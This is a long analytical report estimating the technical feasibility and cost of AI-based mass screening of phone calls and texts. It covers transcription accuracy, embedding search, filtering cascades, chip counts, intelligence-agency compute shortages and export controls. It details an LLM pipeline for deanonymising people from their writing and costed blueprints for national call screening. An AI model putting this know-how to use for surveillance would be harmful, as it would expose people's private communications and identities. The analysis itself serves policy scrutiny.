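On an ordinary phone call, software may not need to separate the speakers, because the network carries each side separately. Godambe and colleagues picked out only the customers' side of their recordings. Separation matters when the sides have been mixed together or several people share a phone.

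Vishnoi, Khurana and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence*, built a system for police body cameras that shows how this works. It processes the audio twice. To separate the speakers, it removes background noise, finds stretches of speech and groups them by similar voice. To transcribe, it leaves the noise in, because they found that cleaning the audio also removed details needed to recognise words. It then assigns each word to the speaker whose stretch of speech overlaps with it most. They tested the system on only eight recordings, totalling less than 32 minutes, so their work is more useful for explaining the method than for judging its accuracy.

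Translation from dialect is still weak in public tests. In the Arabic competition, the best entry for translating speech in eight dialects into English scored 14.2 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation. It scored 27.5 for Jordanian and 8.5 for Moroccan. Only two teams entered, so better systems may well exist. A multilingual language model can also assess a transcript in the original language, so an agency could wait to translate a call until an analyst wants to read it.

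How much these errors matter depends on whether the agency wants the gist of a call or its details. In another part of the competition, teams worked on 989 spoken requests in Tunisian Arabic about things like email, music and the weather. The best system identified the purpose of 76% of the requests. When teams had to extract details, such as a name or a date, the lowest error rate was 94%, though the scoring was strict and one wrong character made a detail count as wrong. The team with that error rate identified the purpose of 66% of the requests, so its system often recognised what a speaker wanted but got the particulars wrong.

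Transcription software also gets details wrong in English. For *VoiceCodeBench*, Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues (2026) had people record 300 workplace segments containing identifiers, file paths and other values that have to be exactly right. The best of 19 systems got every critical value right in 68.7% of the recordings. Systems with fewer word errors were barely more likely to get the values right. An analyst reading a transcript could therefore have some confidence that the cousins in Tunis are arranging a delivery, but much less in the address or phone number that an investigator would need to act on the call.

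### Keywords and meaning

A keyword search finds the message about the van only if the analyst has thought to search for a word in it. A search for "bomb", "gun" and "passport" would miss it. Adding "van", "Friday" and "phones" would find it, but would also return a huge number of messages about house moves and school trips. The NSA's 2006 voice search had the same weakness.

Search by meaning relies on embeddings. An embedding is a vector, often with a thousand numbers or more, that a model computes from a piece of text. The model's training places texts with similar meanings close together, and software measures how close two embeddings *a* and *b* are by the angle between them:

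similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. The software computes an embedding for every message once and stores it. An analyst can then type "arranging a handover without being traced" and get back the messages whose embeddings are closest. The message about the van should rank fairly high, even though it shares no word with the query.

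A message from someone lending friends a van for a phone-free camping weekend would also rank high, because the two texts mean almost the same thing and an embedding can't supply information they leave out. To tell them apart, a model would need context such as the rest of the conversation, or metadata showing that both phones had gone silent on the Friday. A code agreed in advance is even harder to detect. A search by meaning would group "the cake is ready" with messages about real cakes.

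There seem to be no public tests of this kind of search on intercepted messages. The closest evidence comes from *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), which used embeddings to match two sets of Reddit comments by the same person. For about 80% of the people searched for, the right match was among the 15 closest of 10,000 candidates, but the closest candidate was often the wrong one. Embeddings are evidently good at narrowing a search but not at picking the right person from the candidates that remain.

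### The filtering cascade

An agency can make up for this with a filtering cascade, the chain of increasingly capable models that the weak claim relies on. Suppose a small language model reads a million messages and passes on 1% of them. A larger model reads those 10,000 and passes on 2%, leaving 200 for analysts. The small model has to write almost nothing, and the larger, more expensive model reads only one message in a hundred.

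Each stage also loses some relevant material. If the small model keeps 90% of the relevant messages and the larger one keeps 90% of those, analysts get 81%. In the Reddit test, the later stages could find at most about 80% of the matches because the search had already missed the rest. An agency can reduce these losses by letting more messages through, but then it has to run the larger, more expensive model more often. For phone calls, transcription comes first and also loses some relevant material. When analysts are looking for something very rare, most of what reaches them may still be false alarms.

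Summaries can also hide transcription errors. If the software transcribes "van" as "man", a language model might write, in a natural-sounding sentence, that the caller wants someone to bring a man on Friday. An analyst who sees only the summary has no reason to doubt it. One safeguard is to keep the time and a confidence score for every word, as Vishnoi and colleagues' system does, so that the analyst can check the relevant few seconds of audio.

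### Linking text to a person

An agency can usually link a call or text to someone without analysing the content. The metadata includes the phone number, and in many countries the phone company must record the customer's name. Content becomes important when someone switches to a new phone, borrows one or writes under a false name.

Lermen and colleagues ran two main kinds of test to see whether language models can identify people from their writing. The team included researchers from ETH Zurich and the AI company Anthropic.

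In one test, the researchers studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They had a language model summarise each person's posts and remove names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 people, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times and mostly gave no answer for the rest, so its precision, the share of the names it gave that were right, was 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

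The agent depended on web search, which made it hard to tell how much the language model was contributing. So the researchers also built a system that searched a fixed set of profiles in four stages:

- **Extract:** A language model turns a person's posts into a short profile covering things like jobs, interests and places.
- **Search:** The software compares embeddings of the profiles and picks the closest candidates.
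- **Reason:** A cheaper language model chooses the likeliest candidate from this shortlist, and a more capable one checks the choice.
- **Calibrate:** The software uses a confidence score to decide whether to give an answer or none at all.

They used it to match 987 LinkedIn profiles with about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, shortlisting 100 candidates for each profile. They set the confidence threshold so that 99% of the answers were right, then measured recall, the share of true matches that the system found. An older method, adapted from a study that identified Netflix customers by their film ratings, found 0.1%. Embeddings alone found 4.4%, and the full system found 45.1%. Nearly all the gain came from having language models reason about the shortlist, which is a good reason to use the cascade.

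As the pool of candidates grew, recall at 90% precision fell gradually, from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. The researchers extended this trend to estimate recall of 45% with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million, though the larger pool is more than a thousand times the size of any they tested.

People who wrote little were much harder to find. In a test on Reddit users who discussed films in different forums, the system found 3% of those who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more, again at 90% precision.

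The researchers warn that their test profiles were easier to match than most. People who link a forum account to their LinkedIn page probably aren't trying to hide, and may have revealed more about themselves than someone who is. The researchers expect recall to be lower in real use, but argue that wrong answers should be no more common, because a well-calibrated system would give no answer more often. This is plausible for other English-language forums, but none of their tests covered transcripts full of errors, which could give the system false details to match on.

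Several things do carry over to intercepted communications. Private calls and messages are full of the details that the extraction stage looks for, such as relatives, workplaces and appointments. An agency may also have much better records to search than LinkedIn profiles. One of the tests closely resembles the task of tracing a person who has changed phones. The researchers split the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later set, at least a year apart, and had the system match them within a pool of 10,000. It found about a third of the matches at 99% precision. An agency could try to match messages from a number that has gone silent with messages from numbers that have recently become active.

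The amount of text is a more serious difference. The Reddit profiles drew on hundreds of comments, all written by one person. A phone call has two speakers and transcription errors, and people who know each other well leave out much of what a stranger would need to know. The 16-word message about the van reveals nothing about the sender's job, home or interests, so the system would have almost nothing to match until the agency had collected many more messages from the same phone.

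## What it would cost to process a whole country's traffic

The third premise is that a state can afford to process all of its country's calls. A fast speech recogniser processes a ten-minute call in under a second, but people in a large country make hundreds of billions of calls a year. Agencies don't publish what this processing costs them, so the best available test of the premise is an estimate based on how much people talk, how fast the software runs and what computing costs. The formulas are simple, so readers who disagree with an input can replace it and recalculate.

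### How much people talk and text

Americans spent over 2.4 trillion minutes on mobile calls in 2024 and exchanged nearly 2.2 trillion text and picture messages, according to CTIA's *2025 Annual Survey Highlights* (2025). CTIA is the US mobile industry's trade association, and phone companies answer its survey voluntarily, but those that answered the 2017 edition served 97.9% of all estimated connections, according to CTIA's notes on the method. The press release for the next survey, *Americans Used More Wireless Data in 2025 than in the Entire 4G* (2026), has no newer totals for calls or messages.

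The number of minutes people spend on mobile calls has barely changed in years. CTIA counted 2.24 trillion in 2010 and 2.18 trillion in 2017. Mobile data, by contrast, grew about 340-fold between 2010 and 2024. People have only so many hours to talk, so the work of transcribing their calls stays roughly constant while chips get faster.

It is unclear whether CTIA counts each call once or twice. The US telecoms regulator, the FCC, said in a 2011 report that American companies bill both the caller and the receiver for a mobile call within one network, so its minutes appear twice in usage figures. In most other countries only the caller pays, and the minutes appear once. If CTIA's total includes both ends of every mobile-to-mobile call, Americans may have talked for little more than 1.2 trillion separate minutes, so an estimate based on 2.4 trillion could be up to twice the true figure.

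India is a useful second case because it has more people, more languages and less money per person. Its regulator, TRAI, publishes monthly averages rather than a yearly total. For January to March 2026, *The Indian Telecom Services Performance Indicators* (2026) gives 509 outgoing and 508 incoming minutes per mobile subscriber per month. The headline figure of 1,017 minutes adds the two, which counts most calls twice. Under 1% of outgoing minutes go to landlines, so nearly every outgoing minute is also an incoming minute on another mobile.

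Multiplying the monthly outgoing minutes per connection by 12 months and an average of 1.255 billion connections gives about 7.7 trillion minutes a year. This is probably somewhat high, because TRAI's count of connections includes machines that don't make voice calls, such as electricity meters with SIM cards.

Indian subscribers send nine SMS a month each, or about 130 billion a year altogether. Americans exchange roughly 16 times as many, with about a quarter of India's population. Indians do most of their messaging in end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp, so ordinary calls are a much larger source of readable content for an Indian agency than SMS.

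### Chips for transcription

The number of chips needed to keep up with a year's calls is:

chips = *H* / (8,760 × RTFx × *u*)

*H* is the number of hours of audio in the year, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. RTFx is the speed factor, and *u* is utilisation, the share of time a chip spends on useful work. People make more calls at midday than at 4 a.m., but an agency that stores the audio for a few hours can process some of it overnight. A utilisation of 50% leaves room for breakdowns, maintenance and uneven demand.

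The American total of 2.4 trillion minutes is 40 billion hours. With Parakeet, the sum is 40 billion / (8,760 × 1,000 × 0.5), or about 9,100 chips. The Indian total is about 128 billion hours. Here are the results for four recognisers, using speeds that Srivastav and colleagues measured on an A100 chip:

| Recogniser | Speed factor | Chips for US calls | Chips for Indian calls |
|---|---|---|---|
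| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | 1,000 | 9,100 | 29,000 |
| Cohere Labs Transcribe | 418 | 22,000 | 70,000 |
| Whisper Large v3 | 68.6 | 130,000 | 430,000 |
| Meta Omnilingual ASR LLM 7B v2 | 21.2 | 430,000 | 1.4 million |

The first three speeds are for long English recordings and the last is for short clips in five European languages, so the comparison is only rough. The A100 dates from 2020, and an agency with newer chips would need fewer.

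A slower model isn't always more accurate. NVIDIA's Canary Qwen 2.5B ran at only 16.1 times real time, so transcribing American calls with it would take about 570,000 chips, yet it had the same error rate as Whisper. Cohere's model did make slightly fewer errors than Parakeet on the long recordings (9.7% against 10.7%), so an agency might accept paying for 2.4 times as many chips to use it.

To turn chips into money, suppose that renting an A100 costs $2 an hour, including power and the building. The cost of transcribing an hour of audio is then:

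cost per hour of audio = $2 / (RTFx × *u*)

This comes to 0.4 cents with Parakeet, 5.8 cents with Whisper and 19 cents with Meta's model. A year of American calls would cost about $160 million with Parakeet or $2.3 billion with Whisper.

The choice of recogniser matters even more for India, because Parakeet covers only European languages. Whisper would cost about $7.5 billion a year and Meta's model about $24 billion. If Indian engineers trained a recogniser of Parakeet's design on Indian languages, the annual cost could fall to about $500 million. Parakeet's speed comes from its design rather than the languages it covers, and Godambe and colleagues showed that adapting a model to Hindi phone calls is feasible. A state planning to transcribe everything would therefore do well to fund a fast recogniser before buying chips.

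### Tokens for analysis

A minute of English conversation comes to about 200 tokens, so:

tokens = minutes × 200

The American transcripts come to about 480 trillion tokens a year. At $0.10 per million tokens, the price of a small, cheap model, one pass through all of them costs $48 million. This is less than a third of the cost of transcribing them, even with the fastest recogniser in the table. The Indian transcripts come to 1,540 trillion tokens, which would cost $154 million to process. Both figures are probably higher, since many models split Indian scripts into more tokens per word than they do English.

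A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable on sale, costs far more. Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. At those prices, using it to read every American call would cost $2.4 billion a year. If the average call lasts three minutes, there are 800 billion calls a year, and summarising each in 100 tokens would add $2 billion.

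A filtering cascade costs much less:

cost = *T* × (*p*₁ + *f* × *p*₂)

The total cost is *T* × (*p*₁ + *f* × *p*₂), where *T* is the number of tokens in millions, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the prices per million tokens for the cheap and the expensive model, and *f* is the share of tokens that the cheap model passes on to the expensive one. If it passes on 1%, the cost is 480 million × ($0.10 + 0.01 × $5), or $72 million. If it passes on 10%, the cost is $288 million. At these prices, total spending on the expensive model exceeds spending on the cheap one when *f* is above 2%.

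Text messages are short and need no transcription. At 20 tokens each, the 2.2 trillion American messages come to 44 trillion tokens, which a cheap model could read for $4.4 million. Sending a 200-token instruction with every message, to tell the model what to look for, would raise the bill to $48 million. An agency could avoid most of the added cost by putting 50 or 100 messages into each request.

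Transcribing all American mobile calls with Parakeet and running them through the 1% cascade would cost about $232 million a year, or 68 cents for each of the country's 340 million people. That is about 0.3% of the $76.5 billion Congress appropriated for the National Intelligence Program in the 2024 fiscal year. On these figures, screening everything and reading a small share closely (the weak claim) looks cheap for a state. Even having a frontier model read every call (the strong claim) would cost about $2.6 billion, excluding summaries.

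### Why video costs so much more

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, made a similar estimate for video in March 2026. He assumed 100 million cameras in the United States, with a model processing one frame per camera every ten seconds at 1,000 tokens per frame. He estimated the total cost at about $30 billion a year.

A camera that supplies a frame every ten seconds produces about 3.15 million frames a year. At 1,000 tokens a frame, 100 million cameras would produce about 315,000 trillion tokens, so the $30 billion figure implies a price of roughly $0.10 per million tokens. The cheap model above has the same price, but the bill here is more than 600 times as large as for one pass through the country's phone transcripts.

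Cameras produce about 660 times as many tokens a year as calls. At Patel's rate, a camera produces 6,000 tokens a minute, 30 times as many as a conversation. Cameras also run day and night, which makes 53 trillion camera-minutes a year, 22 times the number of call minutes.

Speech needs few tokens because speakers have already put their meaning into words, and the recogniser discards everything else in the sound. A model analysing an image also has to process the wall, the parked cars and the sky, since any of them could matter. Patel's total is also for the most wasteful method. Motion-detection software could drop frames in which nothing has changed, just as a cheap model can drop irrelevant calls.

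### Whether prices fall tenfold each year

Patel also assumed that a given level of AI capability gets ten times cheaper each year. At that rate, his $30 billion figure would fall to $3 billion in 2027 and $300 million in 2028. Reading every American call with a model as good as Claude Opus 4.5 would soon cost less than transcribing the calls.

Data published in 2025 supports a fall at least that fast. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on a standard test fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. That is a 280-fold drop in 23 months, or about 19-fold a year. In March 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score on several tests had fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, with a median of 50. It cautioned that the fastest falls were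 also the most recent, so they might not last.

Both studies track the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score on a test. That model may do worse than the older model it replaces on work the test doesn't cover, and transcripts of mumbled dialect are very different from exam questions. An agency would have to run its own tests before switching to a cheaper model, so its costs would probably fall more slowly than the published prices.

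A customer who always wants the best model sees much smaller savings. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) reports that OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for text written by GPT-4, then its most powerful model. Anthropic's price for Claude Opus 4.5 is $25, less than half as much, but that drop took more than two and a half years. The newer model is far more capable, so most of the progress went into quality rather than lower prices.

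Something similar may be happening with the cheapest models. In April 2025, OpenAI charged $0.10 per million input tokens for its smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano. Patel's calculation implies the same price 11 months later. Over that period, a customer paying that price could expect a better model but not necessarily a smaller bill. Prices can also rise when chips are scarce.

The tenfold rule is therefore reasonable for a fixed task over the few years for which it can be measured, but it's a poor basis for a budget. Patel's forecast for video depends on the rule, but the weak claim doesn't, because calls are cheap enough to screen at today's prices.

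### What token prices leave out

Copying every American phone call would take little network capacity. An average of 4.6 million calls are in progress at any moment, if the total behind that figure counts each call once. A mobile phone compresses speech to roughly 13 kilobits a second, so copying them all would take about 60 gigabits a second on average. In 2012, GCHQ's Tempora drew on links with a capacity of 460 gigabits a second. An agency copying the calls would still need equipment in every network and enough spare capacity for busy hours, and there seems to be no good public figure for the cost.

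A year's audio would fill about 230 petabytes. At $20 a terabyte for bare disks, one copy would cost under $5 million, though servers, spare copies and replacements would multiply this several times. The transcripts would take up about 2 petabytes. An agency short of space could keep the text for years and delete the audio after a month, but analysts could not then check older transcripts for errors, such as "van" transcribed as "man".

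An A100 draws up to 400 watts, and cooling and other equipment might double that. The 9,100 chips would need about 7 megawatts, which is modest for a data centre. Using Meta's slow recogniser for the same calls would take about 345 megawatts. The assumed rent of $2 an hour already covers electricity and an ordinary building, but a secret archive would have the extra cost of guards, vetted engineers and a network cut off from the internet.

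The $48 million cost of reading the transcripts covers one set of questions. If analysts later want to know who has discussed a new drug or a new protest movement, having the cheap model reread the year's calls costs another $48 million, and 100 such rereadings cost $4.8 billion. Analysts can avoid most of this cost by searching stored embeddings first and having a model read only the closest matches.

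A model needs a person's earlier calls to detect that a man who says he has never been to Lyon described his flat there in March. With the cheap model, reading everyone's past year of calls together would cost about $580 million a year if done monthly, $17.5 billion if done daily, and about $110 billion if done afresh with each new call.

A cheaper method is to keep a short profile of each person and give it to the model with every new call. Reading a 1,000-token profile each time would add about $80 million a year, and updating it would add more. But the profile must leave things out, and whoever designs it can't know which details will matter later. Knowing what everybody is talking about, as Schneier predicts, is affordable for single conversations but much harder for conversations spread over a year.

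**Staff.** Someone has to check what the software finds. Suppose that an analyst takes five minutes over each flagged call, costs $50 an hour and works 1,800 hours a year. With 800 billion calls, the number of analysts depends almost entirely on how many calls the software passes on:

| Calls passed to analysts | Number of calls | Analysts needed | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 million | 370 | $33 million |
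| 1 in 1,000 | 800 million | 37,000 | $3.3 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 8 billion | 370,000 | $33 billion |

Musser found the same pattern when he modelled propagandists who have a language model draft social media posts and pay people to approve them. A post written entirely by a person had an expected cost of $0.44, while the computing for a machine-written post cost about $0.01. Human review made up nearly all the rest of the machine-written post's cost, so the savings depended on how quickly people could check drafts and how many they had to reject.

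Unlike propaganda, surveillance requires machines to process an enormous number of calls that no analyst will ever see. When the software flags only one call in 100,000, the $232 million for transcription and screening is seven times the cost of the analysts. The two costs are equal at about one call in 14,000, and above that rate the analysts cost more. Cheaper tokens therefore do little to reduce the total cost for an agency whose filter flags too many calls. These figures also cover only the first five minutes of work, and following a suspect, getting a warrant or making an arrest takes far longer.

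### Compared with people listening

Listening to 40 billion hours of calls would take 22 million people each working 1,800 hours a year, or 11 million if CTIA counted every call twice. No country could hire and train even 11 million listeners, whatever it paid them.

Wages at Russian companies that paid people to post propaganda online give a low estimate of what human listeners would cost, since an American linguist with a security clearance costs much more. Musser used press reports and job advertisements to calculate that these companies paid between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour. At those rates, paying people to listen to every American call once would cost between $56 billion and $380 billion a year. Software would transcribe and screen the calls for about 0.6 cents per hour of audio, roughly 1/240 of the lowest wage and 1/1,600 of the highest.

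The comparison favours the software, because a person who listens to a whole call will understand much of it, while the cascade checks most calls only briefly with a cheap model. A fairer comparison with a human listener might be Whisper followed by a frontier model that processes every transcript. That costs about 12 cents per hour of audio, which is still a twelfth of the lowest wage.

East Germany relied on people to carry out mass surveillance. In 1989 the Stasi, its secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees in a country of 16.4 million, or one for every 180 inhabitants, and well over 150,000 informants. The same ratio would give the United States 1.9 million employees. At $100,000 each, they would cost $190 billion a year, or about $560 per inhabitant, compared with 68 cents for the software.

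But besides listening to calls, Stasi employees recruited informants, searched homes, spied abroad and interrogated prisoners. Software that screens calls would mainly reduce the work of identifying people to intimidate. A state that wanted to frighten its population as the Stasi did would still need many people for the other tasks.

### If the inputs are wrong by a factor of ten

Several inputs are guesses, including the price of renting a chip, the length of a call and the share of calls that the cheap model forwards. The calculations are useful only for conclusions that would hold even if the total were badly wrong.

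If screening American calls cost ten times $232 million a year, the total would be $2.3 billion, or about $7 per person and 3% of the 2024 US intelligence budget. A rich state could still pay that. Machines would also still cost about one twenty-fourth as much as human listeners on the lowest Russian wage. If CTIA counted calls twice, both costs are too high by the same proportion, so the ratio between them doesn't change.

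The strong claim is less certain. Having a frontier model read every American call might cost $2.6 billion, or $26 billion if that estimate is ten times too low. A state could perhaps afford the first figure, but the second is a third of the same budget and would force it to give up much of its other intelligence work. Adding each person's history would raise the cost further.

The estimate also doesn't show what poorer countries can afford, because the cost depends heavily on the software available for their languages. Transcription for India would cost about $500 million with a fast recogniser for its languages, but $24 billion with Meta's, almost fifty times as much. A small country has fewer calls to process, but it may pay more per person than the United States if nobody has built a fast recogniser for its language.

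The estimate of 9,100 chips is also sensitive to error. If it is off by a factor of ten, the true number could be as low as 910, which many organisations could buy, or as high as 91,000, which would be a very large cluster for a government to obtain and hard to keep secret.

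## Whether agencies can get the chips

About 9,100 A100 chips running a fast speech recogniser could transcribe all of America's mobile calls. That would be a small order for an AI company. Yet in May 2026 officials said that American spy agencies, which have one of the largest intelligence budgets in the world, were short of chips. The shortage was of a particular kind of chip, which the agencies could install only in particular buildings.

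### The shortage at US agencies

Current and former officials told The New York Times that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for advanced chips (the story also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*). Part of the money was for data centres that can house Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems, which combine ordinary processors with Blackwell GPUs, released in 2025. The administration was also moving $800 million from other budgets to get some capacity sooner.

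Without these systems, the CIA, the NSA and other agencies could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks. The story described AI as particularly valuable for "finding overlooked communications intercepts", so the shortage affects interception. As a stopgap, the White House let the NSA keep using Mythos, an Anthropic model that also runs on the previous generation of chips, under a contract meant to keep it away from Americans' data.

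Congress still had to approve the $9 billion, and there seems to be no public confirmation that it has. The 2027 defence spending bill also funds the intelligence agencies, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. A text from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) dated 15 November was still a draft awaiting the committee's amendments. *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (Vance, 2026) reports that the House intelligence committee approved its bill in July. The Senate intelligence committee had approved its own in May. Those bills authorise spending, but the agencies still need an appropriation before they can spend the money.

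The public may never see the decision. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) gives the total request for national intelligence as $81.9 billion and puts the details in a classified annex. There also seems to be no public count of the Grace Blackwell systems the agencies have installed.

### Why classified computing lags

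A private company can rent more computing over the internet within minutes, but intelligence agencies can't do this for secret material because their classified networks never connect to the public internet. The chips they use for this material have to be in physically separate data centres with stricter security, and cloud companies cannot quickly convert a commercial site to classified work.

The most sensitive material has to stay inside a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), a sealed room or building that the government has inspected and accredited. Officials must also approve the network and the computers on it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, lists in *Secret Cloud* two sets of government security rules that its cloud for Secret data has to meet. AWS wrote on its public-sector blog that defence contractors can need more than three years to get access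 to classified computing by the traditional route, which includes construction, accreditation, buying equipment and network approval. Amazon was advertising a faster alternative, so it had an interest in making the old route sound slow.

Grace Blackwell systems are even harder to house. A standard rack holds 72 GPUs and draws about 120 kilowatts, several times what designers of older data centres usually allowed for one rack. Air can't carry away that much heat, so the site needs pipes and pumps for liquid cooling. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the agencies had not set aside enough money in earlier years for suitable facilities.

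Electricity is a problem outside intelligence agencies too. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) reported an allegation that Amazon was receiving billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia racks every month, although some of its sites had no power to run them.

Amazon's problems matter to the intelligence agencies because the agencies run most of their classified AI on Amazon's cloud. Amazon opened its first Top Secret cloud region in 2014, years before anyone designed data centres for large language models. It now plans to spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of new capacity for the US government, with construction starting in 2026. In August 2026, Amazon and Nvidia announced plans for 100,000 GPUs for government work classified as Secret or higher. The intelligence agencies would presumably share these with military and other federal users.

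A competitor may reduce this dependence. CoreWeave, which rents GPUs to the largest AI companies, plans to run its cloud in SCIF-accredited data centres, and the defence contractor Leidos would handle accreditation and security. Constantin (2026) wrote in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that "the constraint is not chips but clearance". The officials who complained of a chip shortage could agree with much of this, because they expected a long wait for data centres that could use the money even if Congress had provided it immediately.

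### How many chips $9 billion would buy

Amazon plans to spend $50 billion on 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, including buildings, power and cooling. That is about $38 billion per gigawatt, so $9 billion would buy roughly 0.23 gigawatts.

A Grace Blackwell rack draws 120 kilowatts, or about 1.7 kilowatts per GPU. Cooling and other equipment might bring this to 2 kilowatts. At that rate, 0.23 gigawatts would power about 117,000 GPUs, at an all-in price of around $77,000 each. The true number of GPUs could easily be half or double this, since $50 billion is Amazon's upper limit, the plan includes other kinds of chip, and nobody outside government knows how officials would divide the $9 billion.

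A Blackwell GPU's peak speed is at least seven times an A100's. Real programs rarely get the full benefit, but even if each Blackwell did the work of only three A100s, about 3,000 of them could transcribe every American mobile call. They would fill 42 racks and make up less than 3% of the GPUs that $9 billion buys.

### Why screening can use older chips

The agencies' shortage concerned frontier models, which are far larger than the models needed to screen calls. A model's parameters must fit in the memory of the chips that run it. At two bytes each, Parakeet's 600 million parameters take up about 1.2 gigabytes, and an A100 chip has 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory. A language model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, so it also fits on one chip.

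A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need 2,000 gigabytes of memory, which would take at least 25 of the 80-gigabyte A100s. Those chips would have to exchange data for every token. Grace Blackwell racks suit such models because fast links let all 72 GPUs work almost as one. Agencies also want to use frontier models as agents that search files, write programs and check their own work. An agent may write thousands of tokens to answer a single question, whereas a screening model only has to read a call and score it.

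A rough formula shows how many chips it takes to read transcripts:

chips = *T* × 2*N* / (31.5 million × *S* × *u*)

*T* is the number of tokens in a year. *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and each parameter requires about two calculations. A year has 31.5 million seconds. *S* is the number of calculations a chip can perform per second, and *u* is utilisation. An A100's peak is 312 trillion calculations a second. The table assumes that it achieves 40% of this while working and works half the time. It also assumes that a large model uses 200 billion parameters per token, which is a guess, because the leading companies don't publish the figure.

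| Task, for a year of American mobile calls | A100 chips needed |
|---|---|
| Transcribe everything with Parakeet | 9,100 |
| Read every transcript with an 8-billion-parameter model | 3,900 |
| Read 1% of transcripts with the large model | 980 |
| Read every transcript with the large model | 98,000 |

The first three tasks, which make up the weak claim, need about 14,000 A100s or 4,700 Blackwell GPUs, which is 4% of the $9 billion purchase. An agency could run them on older chips in an ordinary air-cooled data centre and leave the new systems to people who need frontier models.

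Having the large model read every call, as in the strong claim, would require about 107,000 A100s, including those for transcription. That is equivalent to 36,000 Blackwell GPUs, or nearly a third of the purchase, and excludes the chips needed to write summaries. An agency with too few chips for its existing analysts would have to divert chips from other work.

A slow recogniser would make even the weak claim hard to support. Meta's model would need 430,000 A100s for American calls, more than the whole $9 billion could replace. This matters because the NSA mostly collects foreign communications, often in languages that Parakeet doesn't cover.

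### OpenAI's proposal for strategic compute

Four days after the Times story appeared, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress to ask for "strategic compute". By this he meant a ready supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical staff under government control. He compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the oil the United States stores in case its supply fails.

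He argued mainly that AI companies release better models every few months, while the government needs much longer to install the computing to run them. He gave the example of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which could run OpenAI's o3 on secret research because it already had a suitable supercomputer, Venado. He wanted regular investment beyond the single request for $9 billion.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in the proposal. Lehane's letter promoted the company's own cybersecurity programmes, and government computing built for frontier models would give OpenAI somewhere to sell them. The company also had a particular problem that Anthropic did not. Its newest models needed Grace Blackwell, while Mythos could run on chips the agencies already had. (OpenAI would also have needed a new contract, because its agreement with the Pentagon did not include the NSA.)

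The agencies' own difficulties show that the delays Lehane described are real. But chips are poorly suited to stockpiling. Unlike oil, which keeps for decades, they would lose value in storage because Nvidia usually releases a better chip every year. The government would therefore be tempted to use the reserve before an emergency arose. Lehane wrote about cyber defence and scientific research and did not mention interception, but the same chips could screen calls when they weren't needed for other work.

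### What US export controls cover

States without a chip industry depend on foreign suppliers, and the United States can stop many of those suppliers from selling. In October 2022 it began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China, including the A100. It has changed the rules several times since. ML Strategies (2025), a Washington consultancy, described how the administration let some sales resume in 2025 in return for a share of the revenue. That December, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the proceeds. Nvidia's Blackwell chips were still barred from China in May 2026.

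These limits depend on how powerful a chip is, and the H200 has about three times the peak speed of an A100. A Chinese agency that got 5,000 H200s could therefore run the whole weak-claim system for a country with as much speech to process as the United States. Keeping Blackwell chips out of China would do little to prevent that.

Other rules depend on the customer. Since 2021 American exporters have needed a licence to supply almost anything to military intelligence organisations in China, Russia and several other countries. This rule does not cover the police or civilian security services, which more often run the systems that monitor a state's own population. The Commerce Department proposed new restrictions on civilian intelligence and security agencies in July 2024, but had not finalised them a year later.

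The department can also put an organisation on its Entity List, which means suppliers need a licence to sell it American technology. In October 2019 it listed 28 Chinese organisations over the surveillance and repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. One was iFlytek, China's best-known speech-recognition company.

In its August 2026 report, the Senate Intelligence Committee warned that adversaries could use advanced chips for "signals intelligence exploitation" and "mass surveillance". Its bill would require the Director of National Intelligence to assess the risks at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed an export of AI technology. The committee knew of no procedure that ensured the President and Congress got such an assessment. Under the report, the director would judge whether the buyer's surveillance was consistent with US national security interests,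 so a friendly government that planned to monitor only its own citizens might pass the assessment.

### Whether controls can limit surveillance

Supporters of chip controls can cite the Urumqi Cloud Computing Center in Xinjiang, which used American hardware to analyse police video. The New York Times reported in November 2020 that the centre had run on Intel and Nvidia chips since it opened in 2016. Both companies said they had not known of any misuse. Washington put Sugon, the Chinese computer maker behind the centre, on the Entity List in 2019, but by then the centre already had its chips.

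Export controls could limit video surveillance more than call surveillance. Processing video from the 100 million cameras Patel discusses with the same 8-billion-parameter model would take about 2.6 million A100s, too many for any state to smuggle unnoticed.

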